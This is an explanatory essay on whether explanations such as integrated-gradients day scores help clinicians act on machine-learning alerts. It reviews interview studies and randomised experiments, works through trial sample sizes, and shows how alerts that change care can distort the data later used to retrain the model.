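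The researchers plotted integrated gradients scores against the vital signs of a two-year-old. The score rose sharply when the child's oxygen saturation fell below 94 per cent, and three spikes in blood pressure coincided with three spikes in the score. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's logic matches established clinical thresholds.

There are other reasons to expect the match. Integrated gradients grow with a value's distance from its reference, so a sudden change in blood pressure can produce a spike even if the model is no more sensitive to blood pressure at that moment. The researchers also used the 94 per cent threshold in their rule for labelling respiratory deterioration in the training data. One child can't show how often the spikes and the vital signs agree. A spike that coincides with low oxygen also gives the team no extra warning, because the monitor already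 shows the low oxygen.

Alerts would be frequent, since the published rates imply that the respiratory model would have flagged about 236 of the 1,031 quarter-hours in the test data, or 1.5 per journey. Only 12.7 per cent of the respiratory alerts and 16.0 per cent of the cardiovascular ones preceded a deterioration. The respiratory model would have caught 73 per cent of the respiratory deteriorations, and the cardiovascular model would have caught half of the cardiovascular ones.

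The study also shows why a timeline should mark missing data. About 64 per cent of the children had no blood pressure readings from an arterial line, and the researchers deliberately let the model learn from the missing readings, because doctors tend to insert an arterial line in less stable patients. A timeline of only the measured values would leave out part of what the model uses. No clinician used the predictions during a journey. Kapur and colleagues call for validation in other transport services, followed by studies of clinical decisions and patient outcomes.

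### What clinicians say they want

Interviews can help design a display, but they can't show whether it improves care. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined an unexpected alarm for cardiac arrest and wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to the prediction. Clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was, and many worried about alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because there are too many alarms.

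The ten clinicians saw little use for explanations that wouldn't change what they did next. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, doesn't help if the next step is the same at every age. This favours pointing clinicians to a specific result to review over showing them a coloured timeline. Most of the ten already knew about machine learning in medicine, so other clinicians might need more explanation.

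Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Ten of the 14 asked for data such as physiological trends, seven wanted explanations to be simple, short or optional, and six wanted to see the level of certainty or possible bias. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals asked for normal ranges and a more dynamic view of values over time.

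Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians two correct alerts, each with explanations from two methods that disagreed. In one case, only the first method identified the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much, as long as the alert was right. That is reassuring for alerts, but less so for a review pointer, which is meant to send the doctor to the right day. The study also leaves open how clinicians would react to a plausible explanation of a false alarm.

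The closest study to a test of day scores is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* by Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026). They trained a network on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. In an online survey, 39 nurses and physicians assessed five synthetic patients. For each patient, they saw integrated gradients for variables at particular times, a set of changes that would lower the prediction, and a rule sufficient for the prediction. All three explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, and integrated gradients had the largest effects. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several kinds of explanation together.

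However, every participant saw explanations, so the study had no comparison with an alert alone. Participants were also told that the model had rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had checked that the cases looked high-risk. Greater trust was therefore probably appropriate, and the study can't show whether the scores would help clinicians reject a bad prediction.

Percentage points are also preferable because they show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk. Brown and colleagues instead subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation. If the average is +1 point, a measurement that raises the risk by 0.5 points then gets a negative score, as though it had lowered the risk.

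### Experiments with and without explanations

Experiments with a comparison group have had mixed results. The largest tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to see predictions with or without explanations, which were heatmaps on chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure.

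| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 per cent without a model. With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), so they might have helped a little, had no effect or reduced accuracy slightly. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

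The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. A similar fault would probably be harder to notice on a timeline, because a highlighted day on which a doctor ordered a blood culture looks reasonable.

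Even when the model is good, explanations don't always improve decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when a heatmap was added. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

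The results were better in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, where insulin dose recommendations alone did little for clinicians' accuracy but recommendations with reasonable explanations improved it significantly. The researchers suggest that doctors may be unwilling to follow a recommendation they can't inspect. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this directly with 63 surgeons and physicians making decisions about blood products before surgery. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with Shapley values or no explanation. Acceptance is a poor measure of benefit, though, because it also rises when doctors follow bad advice.

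None of these experiments randomised clinicians to an alert with or without day scores and then followed patients. A favourable rating from a language model can't replace such a trial. Yeo and colleagues used a language model to judge the clinical actionability of written explanations, but it was given only the patient's data and two texts. The model that wrote those texts had the full 48-hour table, so a useful remark could have come from the table rather than the scores.

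### The argument over patient-level explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce justified trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They prefer thorough validation, in the original hospital and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

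The main argument for explanations is that validation measures a model's average performance, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. A model with excellent validation results may still base a prediction on a mistyped potassium value or a result carried forward from three days ago. A display that points the doctor to that value could prevent a mistake that no validation study would reveal. With an explanation, doctors might also use a good prediction they would otherwise ignore, as the insulin study suggests.

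Ghassemi and colleagues seem right about the order of priorities. A hospital shouldn't rely on its doctors to notice that a model is biased, especially given Jabbour and colleagues' results. But their objection is weaker against a pointer that only suggests which day to review. A doctor who checks the underlying values loses some time if the pointer is wrong and may find an error in the record if it is right. The danger grows if the doctor stops reading after the highlighted day or takes the score as a reason for treatment.

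At the time of Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Lauritsen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that explainable predictions make it possible to comply with the European Union's data protection regulation, its CE marking for products and the FDA's rules. These rules may have changed, so a hospital introducing such software in late 2026 would need to check the current ones in both places. It would also need evidence that the display is useful on the ward, which compliance alone would not provide.

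### From old records to a trial

Di Martino and Delmastro found several studies that applied explanation methods to health data without assessing the explanations. An assessment of flagged days should begin with past data from another hospital. Before looking at the results, the researchers fix the model, the threshold, the scoring method and the rule for naming a day. They then measure calibration, flags per event and the number of events after unflagged days, and repeat the faithfulness tests. If the second hospital takes its admission swabs a day later, the highest-scoring day may move, which would show that it depended on the first hospital's timetable.

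The next stage is silent running, in which the system makes predictions from live data but staff don't see them. This reveals problems that are hard to see in old records. A culture result may reach the system later than its archived date, and a failed connection may leave a whole ward without vital signs. Researchers can compare the live predictions with predictions computed later from the completed records. They can also count the flags per shift before anyone has to respond to them.

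Only a trial can then show whether the flags help patients. It should have three groups:

- Usual care.
- Alerts with the underlying values.
- The same alerts and values with day scores.

Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the day scores. Randomising wards rather than patients makes sense because a nurse who learns from the display will probably use that knowledge for other patients. The same staff should respond to alerts in both alert groups. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial that tested patient outcomes, notes that for one established warning system it is still unclear whether the tool or simultaneous changes in care made the difference.

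A trial of the alerts has to be large. Suppose mortality is 4 per cent and the researchers hope to lower it to 3 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the number of patients in each group is approximately

$$\frac{7.84\,[\,0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.03 \times 0.97\,]}{(0.04 - 0.03)^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises wards instead of individual patients needs more patients. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the number needed roughly doubles to 10,500.

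Detecting what day scores add to the alerts would be much harder. If adding the scores lowered mortality from 4 to 3.8 per cent, each group would need about 147,000 patients, even before the adjustment for wards. A more realistic main outcome would be the time until staff take an action that independent reviewers consider appropriate. The trial should still record deaths, but it could rule out only a fairly large effect on them.

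Alerts often fail to affect outcomes because nobody acts on them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians assessed 362 sepsis alerts. Thirty per cent of the nurses and 9 per cent of the other clinicians reported that an alert had changed the patient's management. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for a stepped-wedge randomised trial, in which groups of patients switch from usual care to the alert system at different times, in random order. The trial is designed to measure how soon treatments and consultations follow an alert. The researchers put less emphasis on explanations because they doubt that feature scores lead to useful action.

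The results should also include workload and harms. The researchers should record the minutes staff spend on each flag, the extra blood tests, the antibiotics given to patients without an infection, and delays in other patients' care. They should measure these in everyone on the ward, because an analysis of only flagged patients would miss harm to the rest.

### When the flags change the data

A successful system changes the records that researchers will use to judge and retrain it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20 per cent risk of infection for 100 patients, the ward flags them, and extra care halves the risk, so that ten patients get an infection instead of 20. The model now seems to predict twice the real risk, although it was right about what would have happened without the flags.

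If the hospital retrains the model on these patients without recording the extra care, the new model will predict a 10 per cent risk for others like them. With a threshold of 15 per cent, they will no longer get a flag, and without the extra care their risk will return to 20 per cent. The day scores can fall too. If a fever on day 3 used to raise the predicted risk from 4 to 20 per cent and now raises it from 4 to 10 per cent, its score drops from +16 to +6 points, although an untreated fever is just as dangerous as before.

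The hospital should therefore log every flag, whether staff saw it and what they did next. To find out how high the risk would be without a flag, it needs a comparison group or the causal methods used for other treatments. If it introduces the system on different wards at different times, the wards still waiting can serve as a comparison group until they get it too. Later, if the benefit is still in doubt, the hospital could withhold a small random share of the flags, provided it has ethical approval and every patient still gets usual care.

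A ward rule can also produce data that seem to support it. If staff take extra swabs from every patient on days 2 and 3, they will find some infections that they would otherwise have found on day 5. The recorded hazard then rises on days 2 and 3 and falls on day 5, even if the rule prevents no infections. Publishing daily counts of both swabs taken and infections found would help readers see how much of the peak comes from the extra testing.
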